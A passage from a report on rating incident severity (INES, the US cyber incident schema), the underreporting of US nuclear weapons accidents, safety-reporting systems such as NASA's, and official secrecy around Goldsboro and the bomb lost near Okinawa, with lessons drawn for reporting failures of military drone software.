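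- **Barriers at the facility.** This criterion applies only to sites that handle large quantities of radioactive material. It covers cases such as a reactor core that melts while the containment building holds.
- **Defense in depth.** This is the engineers' term for having several safeguards in a row, so that one failure does not cause an accident. The criterion covers events in which some of the safeguards failed and the rest, or luck, prevented any harm. Such events can reach Level 3 but no higher.

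### Rating an event with no release

The manual explains defense in depth with the diesel generators that power a reactor's cooling system if the electricity grid fails. If the grid fails and all the diesels start, the event is a Level 0, because the safeguards worked. If one diesel fails a test while the others and the grid are available, that is also a Level 0. But if staff discover that every diesel has been out of order for a month, the event is probably a Level 3 even though the grid never failed in that time, because grid failures are common enough that the plant was relying on luck.

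The rating depends on how much of the safeguard was still working, whether the problem it guards against occurred, and how often engineers expect that problem. For an operating reactor, an "expected" problem is likely to happen at least once in the plant's life, or more than once in 100 years. An "unlikely" one happens at most once in 10,000 years. The table simplifies the manual's two rating grids by leaving out the frequencies in between.

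| Safeguards still working | Expected problem occurred | Unlikely problem occurred | Guarding against an expected problem that did not occur | Guarding against an unlikely problem that did not occur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The minimum the operating rules allow | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Below that minimum, but enough to cope | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Not enough | 3 or higher | 3 or higher | 3 | 1 |

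In the table, rarity raises the rating when a problem occurs and lowers it when safeguards are broken but nothing happens. A once-in-10,000-years problem is a Level 2 event even if every safeguard then works, because preventing such problems is itself a safeguard, and it failed. Broken safeguards get a higher rating when the problem they guard against is common, because an accident was more likely.

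In one of the manual's worked examples, staff at a plant closed four valves for a test and forgot to reopen them. The reactor then ran for 18 days without the water spray that would protect its containment building after a major leak. Such leaks are rare, and another system could have done part of the spray's job, so the event was rated Level 1. The mishap classes would not have covered it, since nothing broke and the only repair needed was to reopen the valves.

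Raters can add one level for aggravating factors: bad procedures, a poor safety culture, or a common cause failure, in which a single cause disables several devices. Common cause failures are aggravating because a shared fault can disable the backup as well. If one pump fails at random, an identical backup is probably fine, but if the pump fails because of a design error, the backup may fail too.

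The manual also has a method for hazards found before they cause anything, such as a crack in a pipe. Raters first rate the crack as if the pipe had burst, then lower the rating according to how likely a burst was. The manual gives no formula for this reduction, so raters must use their judgement.

### Fukushima's three ratings

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The next day Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency gave the accident at the first reactor a provisional rating of Level 4, an "accident with local consequences". That day the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometers to leave. On 18 March the agency raised the rating to Level 5, with a separate rating for each of three reactors. On 12 April the agency treated the three as one event, which it rated Level 7, the same as Chernobyl.

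Each level on the scale is ten times as severe as the one below, so the official severity had risen a thousandfold in a month. The estimate of the total release changed in April, but most of the radioactive material had already escaped in March. The agency put the total at 370,000 terabecquerels and Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission put it at 630,000, both far above the threshold for Level 7.

The rules partly explain the low initial rating. The manual recommends a provisional rating when the facts are incomplete, to prevent rumors. Raters are likely to base that rating on what has happened so far, even if a large release is possible, so the rating of a worsening accident starts low and climbs. The manual warns governments not to base emergency decisions on the scale, and the evacuation order shows that Japan's government did not. But the public heard "local consequences" and the evacuation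 order at about the same time.

Other experts also rated the accident higher. France's nuclear regulator publicly put it at Level 6 on 15 March, three days before Japan moved to Level 5, the same rating as Three Mile Island. Japan kept that rating for 25 days, then raised it to Chernobyl's level because of a new calculation. The rating alone didn't show why it had changed, so someone following the news could reasonably have concluded either that something terrible had just happened or that officials had been hiding the truth for a month.

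It is hard to say how much this reduced trust, because the Japanese authorities were losing trust for other reasons in the same weeks, including their handling of radiation forecasts. Some indirect evidence suggests that the ratings were a problem. The IAEA (2018) described a draft revision of the manual that took account of Fukushima and added a chapter on communicating with the public, to address difficulties that information officers had with the scale. This shows that officials struggled to explain the ratings, but not what the public thought of them.

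Provisional ratings are still standard practice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells its staff to send one if they need more than 48 hours to work out the consequences of an event (*International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation*, 2026). A range such as "Level 5 so far, possibly 7" would have been a more honest account of what Japan's regulator knew than a single number was, and an AI code could require such ranges.

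### Where INES is inconsistent

The IAEA itself warns against using INES to compare the safety of plants or countries, partly because the border between Level 0 and Level 1 is hard to apply consistently, and partly because too few events reach Level 2 or above for a meaningful comparison. Patricia Milligan of the NRC, who chaired the 2018 meeting on the draft revision, said it would "bring greater consistency", which implies that the existing edition had too little.

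The worked examples support this. In one, a diesel generator failed a routine test, and staff did not test the other two safety systems, although the rules required it. Both systems were later found to work. The raters raised the basic rating from Level 0 to Level 1 because staff had broken the rules. Eighteen days without a containment spray was also rated Level 1.

The scale is even cruder at the top. Fukushima and Chernobyl are both rated Level 7, although Japanese estimates put Fukushima's release of radioactive material at between 7% and 12% of Chernobyl's. A tenfold difference should be worth a whole level, but Level 7 has no upper limit. Because of the Level 3 cap, a month without emergency power at a reactor ranks below an accident with an industrial radiation source that kills one worker, even though a single storm could have turned the power loss into a meltdown.

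Participation in INES is voluntary, and each country rates its own events. The IAEA asks for a report within 24 hours if possible when an event reaches Level 2 or attracts international interest, but INES is a communication tool and creates no legal duty to report. A government has some incentive to rate an event Level 1 if a Level 2 rating would embarrass it.

INES also applies only to civilian incidents, so a fire in a nuclear weapons bunker has no official level. Popular lists of rated accidents nevertheless often include Windscale and Kyshtym, which both happened at sites that produced material for bombs. The scale excludes deliberate attempts to expose people to radiation as well, and any harm unrelated to radiation, such as a worker's fatal fall at a power station.

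Under the INES method, the runaway drone would probably rate near the top of the defense-in-depth range, whereas the mishap classes put it in their lowest class. A lost radio link is an expected problem, and the software that was supposed to handle it failed. The operator could not intervene because doing so required the same link. Only a dummy warhead and a tree kept the drone from killing a family.

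But INES would also lower the rating. It sets a lower maximum for activities that can do less harm, and a small drone can do far less than a reactor. That maximum is based on the harm one source or facility could do, even if there are 2,000 copies, and a common cause can raise the rating by only one level. The method also requires an estimate of how often each problem occurs. A reactor's safety analysis lists possible problems and their estimated frequencies, but nobody has a comparable list for a drone whose software changed last week.

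### The US scale for cyber incidents

The US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema, introduced by a 2016 presidential directive, adds a forecast, which neither of the other scales handles well. Its levels are baseline (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3), severe (4) and emergency (5).

The definitions rely largely on probability. A Level 1 incident is unlikely to affect public safety, national security or other national interests, while a Level 2 may affect them. A Level 3 is likely to have a demonstrable impact on them, and a Level 4 is likely to have a significant one. A Level 5 "poses an imminent threat" to critical infrastructure on a wide scale, according to the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. If an intruder gained control of a power grid, the incident could therefore be a Level 5 before any damage was done.

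The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Annexes* present the schema beside the federal scale for physical disasters so that officials can compare them. The worst cyber incident is a Level 5, while the worst disaster is a Level 1, which seems like it could easily cause confusion in an emergency.

Forecasts are hard to standardize. CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2018), from a security research center at the University of Maryland, criticized the directive for providing no standard way to rank incidents on the scale. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025), a draft for public comment, calls the schema a "qualitative baseline" and still lists a national scoring process as future work. It also notes that an incident may be more severe in one sector than in another, and that many sectors have written their own versions of the schema.

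CISA does have a formula for incidents that federal agencies report to it. The factors include the effect on services, the information lost, how hard recovery will be, who the attacker seems to be and the potential impact. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, the score is a weighted average between 0 and 100:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the score for one factor, each w is that factor's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The total determines a priority, from baseline to emergency.

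Averaging can hide one extreme danger among low scores, a weakness that the INES rule of taking the highest result avoids. Suppose there are eight factors with equal weights (the real weights differ), and an incident scores 100 for potential impact and 20 for everything else. The average is only 30. The runaway drone would have this profile, with little damage, an easy recovery and a very bad worst case.

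CISA sensibly requires agencies to report only what happened to their systems, while its own analysts assess the potential impact and the attacker's identity. A drone unit could likewise report that its drone had chased a car and leave it to someone with access to the software to work out how many other drones might do the same.

The schema is less useful for accidents because it was designed with attackers in mind. According to CISSM's brief, its rankings depend on the actions observed, their intended consequences, and their scope and scale. If a foreign intelligence service had planted the faulty update in the drones, analysts could rate the incident by what the attackers were trying to do, but if a programmer had written the same code by mistake, the drones would still chase the same cars and analysts would have no intention to rate.

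## The duty to report and why nuclear events went uncounted

All of these scales rate events that somebody has reported. If the operator whose drone chased a family's car had swept up the wreckage and told nobody, no analyst could have rated the event.

Whether an incident gets reported depends on who must report it, what that person has to know before the duty applies, and what happens to people who report. The US nuclear record shows how such a duty can fail, because researchers can now compare the official count of accidents with a formerly secret list.

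### What makes people report

Military codes usually place the duty to report on a commander, because when everyone shares a duty, people easily leave it to somebody else. But commanders mostly hear about events from subordinates, and often from the person who made the mistake. So a report often depends on two people it could embarrass, such as a handler who dropped a bomb and the handler's commander.

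The effect of a reporting duty also depends on what triggers it. If officers must report only when they know an event has met a threshold, they can avoid reporting by not looking. If suspicion is enough, headquarters will get more false alarms, but each usually takes little more than a phone call to resolve. A rule can also cover what an officer should have known. This removes the incentive not to look, but it lets a superior use hindsight to punish someone who honestly missed the signs.

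Sometimes people know about a nuclear event and don't report it. Eric Schlosser, the journalist who wrote *Command and Control* (2013), a history of US nuclear weapons accidents, gave an example of an event that nobody reported in *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023). A weapons designer had told him about technicians at a Florida air base who accidentally charged an atomic bomb's X-unit, the part that sends electricity to the detonators. The technicians were terrified that the bomb would go off, but it didn't.

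A simple inequality shows why threats alone don't fix this. If people cared only about their careers, they would report a mistake when

R < p × C

Here R is the penalty for reporting the mistake, C is the penalty for hiding it, and p is the chance that someone finds out. If one hidden mistake in 20 comes to light, C must be more than 20 times R for the penalties to favor reporting. An armed force that already ends careers over reported mistakes can threaten little worse for hiding them. Lowering R encourages reporting no matter how small p is. The formula leaves out conscience and concern for friends, which also lead people to report.

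Even a mild-looking statistic can raise R. The U.S. Air Force's 1993 nuclear safety directive measured compliance by "deviations from a zero baseline", which included Broken Arrows, Bent Spears and violations of the safety rules. Staff charted the deviations every October. The directive treated a deviation as a reason to look for a cause, but a commander whose unit had the only one on the chart may have seen it as a mark against the unit.

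### What the official list counts

The official count of 32 accidents comes from the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*. Researchers from the Defense and Energy Departments compiled it in December 1980 and January 1981 by searching the available records and applying the definition of an accident then in force. That definition was close to the current one for a Broken Arrow, but it also included the theft, seizure or loss of a weapon, which the Air Force now reports as Empty Quiver, and launches that could create a risk of war, which it now reports as Nucflash.

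Each entry is one event, however many weapons were on board. The definition depends mostly on outcomes, so an event could come close to a nuclear explosion and still not count if nothing burned, leaked or went missing. Conversely, Schlosser told Drollette that 16 of the 32 accidents could not have led to a nuclear detonation, in some cases because the bomb had no nuclear core.

The total rose from 17 in the first public list in 1968 to 27 by 1977, according to *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014), though the Pentagon's own introduction gives 26 for 1977. Only one of the 32 accidents, the 1980 Titan II missile explosion in Arkansas, happened after 1968, so nearly all the growth came from older events that officials had not listed before.

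The researchers also removed two events from the 1968 list. In one, a small retrorocket on a Titan missile fired without damaging the missile or its warhead. In the other, a warhead separated from a Navy Terrier missile, fell about eight feet and was dented. They classed the Terrier event as a "significant incident".

The list also has an odd gap in its dates. It has five accidents in 1950 and then none until March 1956, although the nuclear stockpile grew several times over in those years. The researchers acknowledged that reporting rules had varied among the services in the early period. They thought it "possible but not likely" that an early accident had gone unreported.

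### Where the larger numbers come from

Schlosser's book made famous a study commissioned by Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons. The study found that at least 1,200 weapons were involved in "significant" accidents and incidents between 1950 and March 1968. Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013) dates the study to 1970 and contrasts its figure with the official 32, but the study counted weapons and the official figure counts events. A lightning strike on a C-124 transport plane carrying nine warheads, for example, was one event involving nine weapons.

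The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967) also lists about 1,000 events over 225 pages. Schlosser obtained the secret Pentagon document under the Freedom of Information Act.

| Count | Period | What it counts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official summaries, 1981 | 1950 to 1980 | Accidents | 32 |
| Pentagon list, 1967 | July 1957 to March 1967 | Accidents and incidents | About 1,000 |
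| Sandia study | 1950 to March 1968 | Weapons in significant accidents and incidents | At least 1,200 |
| Navy records released in a lawsuit | 1965 to 1977 | Navy accidents and incidents | 381 |

Most of the gap between 32 and 1,000 comes from the definition used. The people who handled the weapons did report these events, and the Pentagon filed them, but few led to any of the results in the 1981 definition. Of the first 43 accidents in the 1967 list, ten involved only inert or training weapons. In one of the incidents, a forklift driver pushed 16 boxes of explosive castings off a trailer. About a dozen of the 43 seem to match entries in the official summaries, including the expected crashes and fires.

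Even the figure of 1,000 is not an exact count of events. One entry covers three crashes in which aircraft burned with live weapons aboard. Another describes a bomb on a dolly that broke away from its truck and rolled into a ditch, then adds that five similar incidents had occurred. The list supposedly starts in July 1957, but its account of an aircraft hitting a bunker full of bombs closely resembles a July 1956 crash in the official summaries.

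The definition leaves out some frightening events as well as the forklift incident. Lightning hit four Jupiter missiles in Italy, and in two of the warheads it released tritium gas into the core, a step that prepares a weapon to explode at full strength. In 1962, four Mark 28 hydrogen bombs came off an aircraft at an overseas base with their switches in the armed position. After seven months, a Sandia investigator traced the fault to a loose nut in the aircraft, which had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line. The Defense Department didn't consider this an accident under its definition. On a scale that counts lost safeguards, as INES does, four armed hydrogen bombs would surely rank above a coreless bomb dropped into the sea.

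### Events that are missing anyway

Some accidents went uncounted for reasons other than definitions. In January 1961, a pilot at Lakenheath in England started the engine of an F-100 fighter on alert, and its fuel tanks fell off and caught fire. Flames engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the aircraft before firefighters put them out. Schlosser argued that the accident should count as a Broken Arrow, and that it is missing from the list because it happened overseas, where accidents are easier to hide, and because both governments denied it.

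But the official list includes an almost identical accident from January 1959. An F-100 on alert at an unnamed Pacific base dropped its fuel tanks when someone pressed the starter button, causing a fire that crews put out in about seven minutes. That accident was also overseas, and it was less dangerous because the bomb's nuclear capsule was not near the aircraft. So neither the definition nor the location alone explains why Lakenheath was left off the list.

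The 1967 list contains another puzzling case, in which a fire in a storage building burned the explosives in a T-4 atomic demolition munition from the war reserve. The 1981 definition covers the burning of a weapon, even an unassembled one, but the official list has no such fire. Burning 762-millimeter rocket motors did the damage. Their caliber matches the Army's Honest John rocket, yet the summaries state that the Army never had an event serious enough to include. The researchers may have had a good reason to leave the fire out, but they didn't give one.

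Maggelet and Oskins also point to four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. They don't know why the Pentagon left these launches off its list. It was hardly keeping them secret, since it had told the press about at least two of them at the time.

Events that nobody reported are harder to find. Harold Agnew, later the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited a NATO base in 1960 and saw handlers unloading a Mark 7 atomic bomb by pulling out its arming wires, which started the arming sequence. Schlosser believes that crews rarely wrote such mistakes down. By his account, the services reported poorly until 1959 and then sent in about 130 reports a year. That rate would produce a little over 1,000 reports from 1959 to March 1967, so there must be almost none from the early and middle 1950s.

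Carl Carlson, a physicist at Sandia, ran into this problem in 1959 while writing a safety study. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes him collecting accident data from "recalcitrant armed services". He recommended that the Pentagon set up a channel to send information about every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that oversaw weapon design. The timing of his recommendation fits the rise in reports, but the Archive could not establish whether or when the channel opened.

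The Black Vault requested the Navy's summary of its nuclear weapon accidents from 1975 to 1977 in 2009, and learned in 2015 that officials had shredded it. The official list includes two Navy accidents from the period in which the Navy recorded 381 accidents and incidents.

The figure of 32 is therefore probably at least a handful too low, even by the Pentagon's own definition. Nobody knows how many dangerous events are missing from every list. Schlosser said "a lot" when Drollette asked for the real number.

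### Sagan's argument

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, offered an explanation for gaps like these in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and that leave little time to intervene. Sagan argued that an organization's own incentives make it harder to learn from smaller failures in order to prevent serious accidents.

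An organization that learns by trial and error needs accurate reports of its errors. The first people to see an error are often those who made it, or their immediate superiors, and if the organization assigns blame, they have a reason to hide it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged the new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own. When the Air Force investigated, according to Sagan, someone altered the evidence so that higher authorities would not find out.

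Loyalty strengthens the motive not to report, because a report embarrasses the whole unit. Sandia engineers once showed the military what they called "goofproofers", new devices that would prevent handlers from arming a weapon by mistake. Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive (2022). Yet the 1967 list includes many cases of handlers dropping bombs and pulling the wrong wires.

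Sagan's next premise is that senior officials can choose the explanation of an accident that does them the least harm, because the causes are usually unclear at first. Blaming an operator's mistake is more convenient than blaming a bad design. Officials also have reason to resist warnings. In 1974, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler wrote that seven air-delivered weapon systems had safety problems serious enough to require repair or retirement. William Stevens, the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department, described the response from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission as "mostly delaying actions". Some defense officials reacted furiously to a briefing at which Sandia staff displayed burned weapon parts.

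Finally, secrecy stops reports from reaching people who could use them. Stevens read accident reports at the Defense Atomic Support Agency in 1968, but neither he nor Robert Peurifoy, another leading safety engineer at Sandia, saw the 1967 list until Schlosser showed it to them decades later. They had never heard of many of the events on it.

If these premises hold, an organization's records will make it look safer than it is, and its leaders will worry less than they should. The same near misses will recur until one coincides with a failed safeguard. Sagan's argument holds even if people report many events, as long as the ones they most want to hide are also the ones the organization could learn the most from.

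### The high-reliability reply

The opposing school grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1980s. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company, all of which ran dangerous operations with surprisingly few disasters. They credited this record to leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training and a habit of looking for small failures.

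Their work challenges the premise about blame. This school often tells the story of a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool. The next day, the sailor's superiors commended him in a ceremony on deck.

La Porte also objected, in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), that Sagan had wrongly treated the Berkeley group's research as a theory. The group had described how some organizations achieve very good safety records, without promising that any organization could avoid accidents forever.

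The nuclear record gives this side some support. Weaver points out in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that there has never been an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation. The military also learned from some of its accidents. After a wheel casting failed on a B-47 bomber in 1958 and the plane burned with a bomb aboard, the Air Force suspended exercise alerts and checked the wheels of its other B-47s. In 1962, Sandia engineers found that radio or radar signals could trigger a safety device in the B27 bomb. The bombs went into safe storage until the engineers replaced the part, although no accident had forced them to act.

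By 1968, accidents had exposed 23 weapons directly to fire, and none had produced a nuclear explosion. Twenty-three cases are far too few to show that the weapons met the Pentagon's standard that year, which was a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion per accident. Even if the chance had been 12% for each weapon exposed to fire, there would have been about a 5% chance of no nuclear explosion in all 23 cases.

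Sagan's theory has its own weakness because it can explain almost any record. A supporter can read many reports as a sign of danger and few as a sign of suppression. The theory's best support is specific evidence, such as the Malmstrom case, that people hid what they knew.

Both sides may be right about the places they studied. On a flight deck, a lost tool endangers everyone nearby, and many people can see the sailor looking for it. Nobody else sees two technicians in a locked bunker with a charged X-unit, and no evidence remains once the charge has drained away. A software operator who rejects a false target alone at a screen is probably more like the technicians, unless the system keeps a log that someone reads.

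### Separating causes from blame

The US military's main remedy is safety privilege and the separation of safety investigations from legal ones. In the Air Force, a witness who has been promised confidentiality can tell safety investigators, "I misread the gauge." The investigators give the legal board the physical evidence and maintenance records but withhold the witness's statement and their own conclusions. The legal board has to interview the witness again, and the witness can refuse to give incriminating answers.

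The courts have backed this arrangement. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a federal appeals court let the Air Force withhold confidential witness statements about a bomber crash, but not the mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not force the Air Force to release such statements.

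Most of the evidence that privilege makes witnesses more candid is the opinion of the officers who run the system. They may well be right, but the services promise privilege so routinely in serious cases that there is no obvious comparison group. Privilege also helps only once an investigation exists, and an operator deciding whether to mention a near miss needs to know what will happen if someone opens one.

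### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Civil aviation dealt with that decision more directly after a crash in December 1974. A TWA crew misunderstood its approach clearance for Washington's Dulles airport, descended too early and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

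The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA could also suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which neither employs nor licenses airline pilots, took over collecting the reports.

A pilot, controller or mechanic describes the event and signs a detachable identification strip. NASA's analysts may call with questions, then return the strip and remove identifying details before the report enters the database. They send warnings about urgent hazards to the FAA and others. FAA rules prohibit using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

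The system also offers limited immunity. If the FAA discovers a violation by other means, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend the reporter's license if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also have filed the report within ten days and have had no FAA violation in the previous five years. This can push R in the inequality below zero, because a pilot who reports a mistake is better protected than one who stays silent.

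The offer has brought NASA well over a million reports. It is harder to show that the system has prevented crashes. US airlines became much safer over the same decades, but they also gained better radar, collision-avoidance systems and ground-proximity warnings, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

Copying the system inside an armed force would be difficult because the same institution employs, promotes and prosecutes its people. The nearest equivalent to NASA would be a body outside the chain of command, with staff cleared to read about classified systems. That body would also have to decide what counts as inadvertent. An operator who approved a false target after two seconds might have made an honest mistake or stopped checking targets weeks earlier.

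### Gaps in military mishap data

Even when units report incidents, the records may lack the data needed to identify causes. *Military Aviation Mishaps*, a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that the services' safety centers had not fully standardized their aviation mishap data and did not consistently collect information about training. This made it hard to test the common suspicion that pilots were crashing because they flew too little.

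The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, which Congress created in 2018, counted more than 6,000 mishaps in training and routine operations from fiscal 2013 to 2018. These mishaps killed 198 people and destroyed 157 aircraft. In its 2020 report, the commission called for a joint safety council that could set common data standards, and Congress established one the following year.

Both bodies focused on poor records of mishaps that units had reported, not on mishaps that never reach the database. A case from 2001 is closer to what Sagan had in mind. The Marine Corps relieved the commander of its V-22 Osprey training squadron after the Navy secretary's office received an anonymous letter and a tape recording of the commander telling Marines to falsify maintenance records. The Osprey had crashed twice the year before, killing 23 people, and the Pentagon was about to decide whether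 to begin full production.

### Reading a rise in reports

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose a force has 100 near misses in one year and its people report 10 of them. The next year it promises not to punish anyone, near misses fall to 80, and people report half of them. Reports have risen from 10 to 40 even though the force has become safer.

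Something like this happened in Denmark. A 2001 law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for most mistakes they reported, and made it an offense not to report. The air traffic service received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before, because controllers were reporting more incidents rather than because of a comparable rise in danger.

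The jump to 130 nuclear reports a year after 1959 probably had a similar cause, at least in part. The arsenal was also growing quickly, so some of the increase may have been real. Better reporting and worse safety would have looked the same on the Air Force's zero-baseline charts.

One way to distinguish better reporting from a real rise in incidents is to compare minor events with events that nobody can hide. If reports of near misses double while deaths and destroyed aircraft hold steady, better reporting is the more likely explanation. This method works poorly for rare disasters, because their count may not change at all. The number of accidental nuclear detonations has stayed at zero regardless of how good the reporting was.

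Another method uses two independent sources to estimate how many events appear in neither. Suppose software logs record 60 false target labels in a month, operators report 40, and 20 appear in both. Operators reported 20 of the 60 logged events, or one in three. If they report one in three of all events, their 40 reports imply a total of about 120. The two sources together contain 80, so about 40 went unrecorded.

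The estimate assumes that operators are no more likely to report a logged event than an unlogged one. If the log and the operators tend to catch the same obvious errors, the real total is higher than the estimate. Neither source will include a false label that passes the software's checks and looks right to the operator.

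## How secrecy shaped the public record of nuclear accidents

A unit could report a nuclear accident on time, and engineers could investigate it thoroughly, without the public learning what they had found. Officials usually had a good reason to withhold some information, but in most of the best-documented cases they withheld more than that reason required, and in some they told the public things that weren't true.

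### Neither confirm nor deny

The basic US rule is to neither confirm nor deny that nuclear weapons are at any particular place. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance for Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2023) contains the current version and gives the exact words press officers must use, "even when such location is thought to be known or obvious". The rule works only if the answer never varies, because if officers denied having weapons wherever there were none, a refusal to answer anywhere else would reveal that weapons were there.

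The department says the policy keeps useful information from enemies, strengthens deterrence and protects the weapons from saboteurs and terrorists. The policy also lets allied governments host American nuclear weapons without admitting it to their voters, which the department doesn't mention.

Accidents are the main exception. If the public is or may be in danger, the officer in charge of the response must confirm that nuclear weapons are present. The officer may also confirm or deny their presence to calm widespread alarm. Overseas, the host government must agree to any public confirmation, but the United States must still notify the authorities if people could be in danger.

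The exception for public alarm used to be stronger. In 2015, the Federation of American Scientists' *Exceptions to the “No Comment” Rule on Nuclear Weapons* noted that officials were still "required" to confirm or deny when this would prevent widespread alarm. The 2023 edition leaves it to the officer's discretion. The change may have been meant to fix inconsistent wording, because the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Accident and Incident Public Affairs (PA) Guidance* (1993) used "required" in the policy section and "may" in the procedures.

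The department's 1993 directive allowed officers to name plutonium or uranium as a hazard but not to give the amount, which was classified. It also supplied fill-in-the-blank press releases. One describes the cargo as "hazardous material, classified cargo, or unarmed nuclear weapon(s)", so a cautious officer could pick the vaguest term. Two include the optional sentence "There is no danger of nuclear detonation."

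These exceptions cover whether a weapon is present and whether people nearby are in danger now. None of them requires anyone to tell the public afterward how close the weapon came to exploding.

### Goldsboro and the last switch

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. Three of the eight crew members died. Newspapers reported at the time that the plane had carried nuclear bombs, and the Air Force told them there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion.

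Twenty years later, the Pentagon included the crash in its official list of 32 accidents, which it prepared because of the 1980 Titan II explosion, according to Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). According to the entry, one bomb's parachute opened and it suffered little damage, while the other bomb fell free and broke apart. The entry also describes the search for a missing piece containing uranium, which the Air Force never recovered. It does not mention how close either bomb came to exploding.

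Engineers at Sandia had worked that out by February 1961. The crew could partly arm the bombs by pulling cords that removed safety pins, and the aircraft pulled those cords as it twisted apart. The first bomb then behaved as if dropped on a target. Its generator started, its parachute opened and its batteries switched on. When it hit the ground, it sent a firing signal, and only a switch still set to "safe" stopped the signal from reaching the detonators.

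The second bomb was further from exploding because its parachute never opened, which interrupted the sequence. But the National Security Archive found in Sandia's report that the impact had turned that bomb's switch to "armed" and broken the contacts the switch needed to work. A crash could therefore move the same kind of switch that had prevented an explosion moments earlier.

Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the 1961 accident over North Carolina in a secret memo in 1969. He wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina* reports that he also concluded the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers constantly in the air. Eric Schlosser obtained the memo while researching *Command and Control*, and Jones's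 judgement about the switch reached the public in September 2013 through WWNO's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) and many other reports.

The safeguards at Goldsboro were not independent, because the breakup of the aircraft defeated several of them at once. The type of switch that held had also failed in other incidents. Both facts weaken a defense that could be made of the Air Force, that the switch worked and that a system with several safeguards is supposed to survive the loss of most of them.

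The public had already seen claims similar to Jones's conclusion. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), which reprinted the Pentagon's list with critical notes, quoted Daniel Ellsberg's claim that five of six safety devices had failed and the physicist Ralph Lapp's claim that a single switch had prevented an explosion. But it gave each bomb a yield of 24 megatons, about six times the actual figure. Jones had written the 1969 memo partly to correct errors in Lapp's account. For over fifty years, the public had official accounts that understated the danger and critics' accounts that badly overstated the bombs' yield, and could not tell which were closer to the truth.

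The Air Force had good reason to keep some of this secret in 1961. A description of the pins and switches that arm a hydrogen bomb could have helped someone who had stolen one, and the same model stayed in service for several more years. But the Air Force could have disclosed that most of one bomb's safeguards had failed without explaining how any of them worked. Once that model was retired, even details of its wiring were of little use to a thief.

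Officials also worried about public opinion. A 1959 Sandia study warned that an accidental nuclear explosion could cause "public and diplomatic reactions leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness". The study was about explosions, but an honest account of the narrow escape at Goldsboro could have had a similar, milder effect. The Air Force kept bombers on airborne alert until 1968, and the people they flew over had no way to judge whether the flights were worth the risk.

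### The bomb lost near Okinawa

On 5 December 1965 an A-4 attack jet rolled off an elevator of the aircraft carrier USS *Ticonderoga* and sank in about 16,000 feet of water with its pilot, Lt. D. M. Webster, and a one-megaton hydrogen bomb. The Pentagon's 1981 list describes the accident in three sentences, doesn't name the ship and gives the location as "more than 500 miles from land".

The real distance was 80 miles. In May 1989, *Newsweek* and Greenpeace revealed that the bomb lay near the Ryukyus, the Japanese island chain that includes Okinawa. Deseret News' *U.S. admits losing H-bomb near Japan in '65* reported that many Japanese were outraged. Pentagon spokesman Dan Howard said a State Department document had later corrected "from land" to "from the Asian mainland". He conceded that the 1981 report "was not complete" but denied a cover-up, according to Deseret News' *1965 N-bomb on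 Pacific floor poses no danger, U.S. says*.

The corrected version was true but still misleading, because Japan is not on the Asian mainland. The Japanese government remembered receiving this version in 1981.

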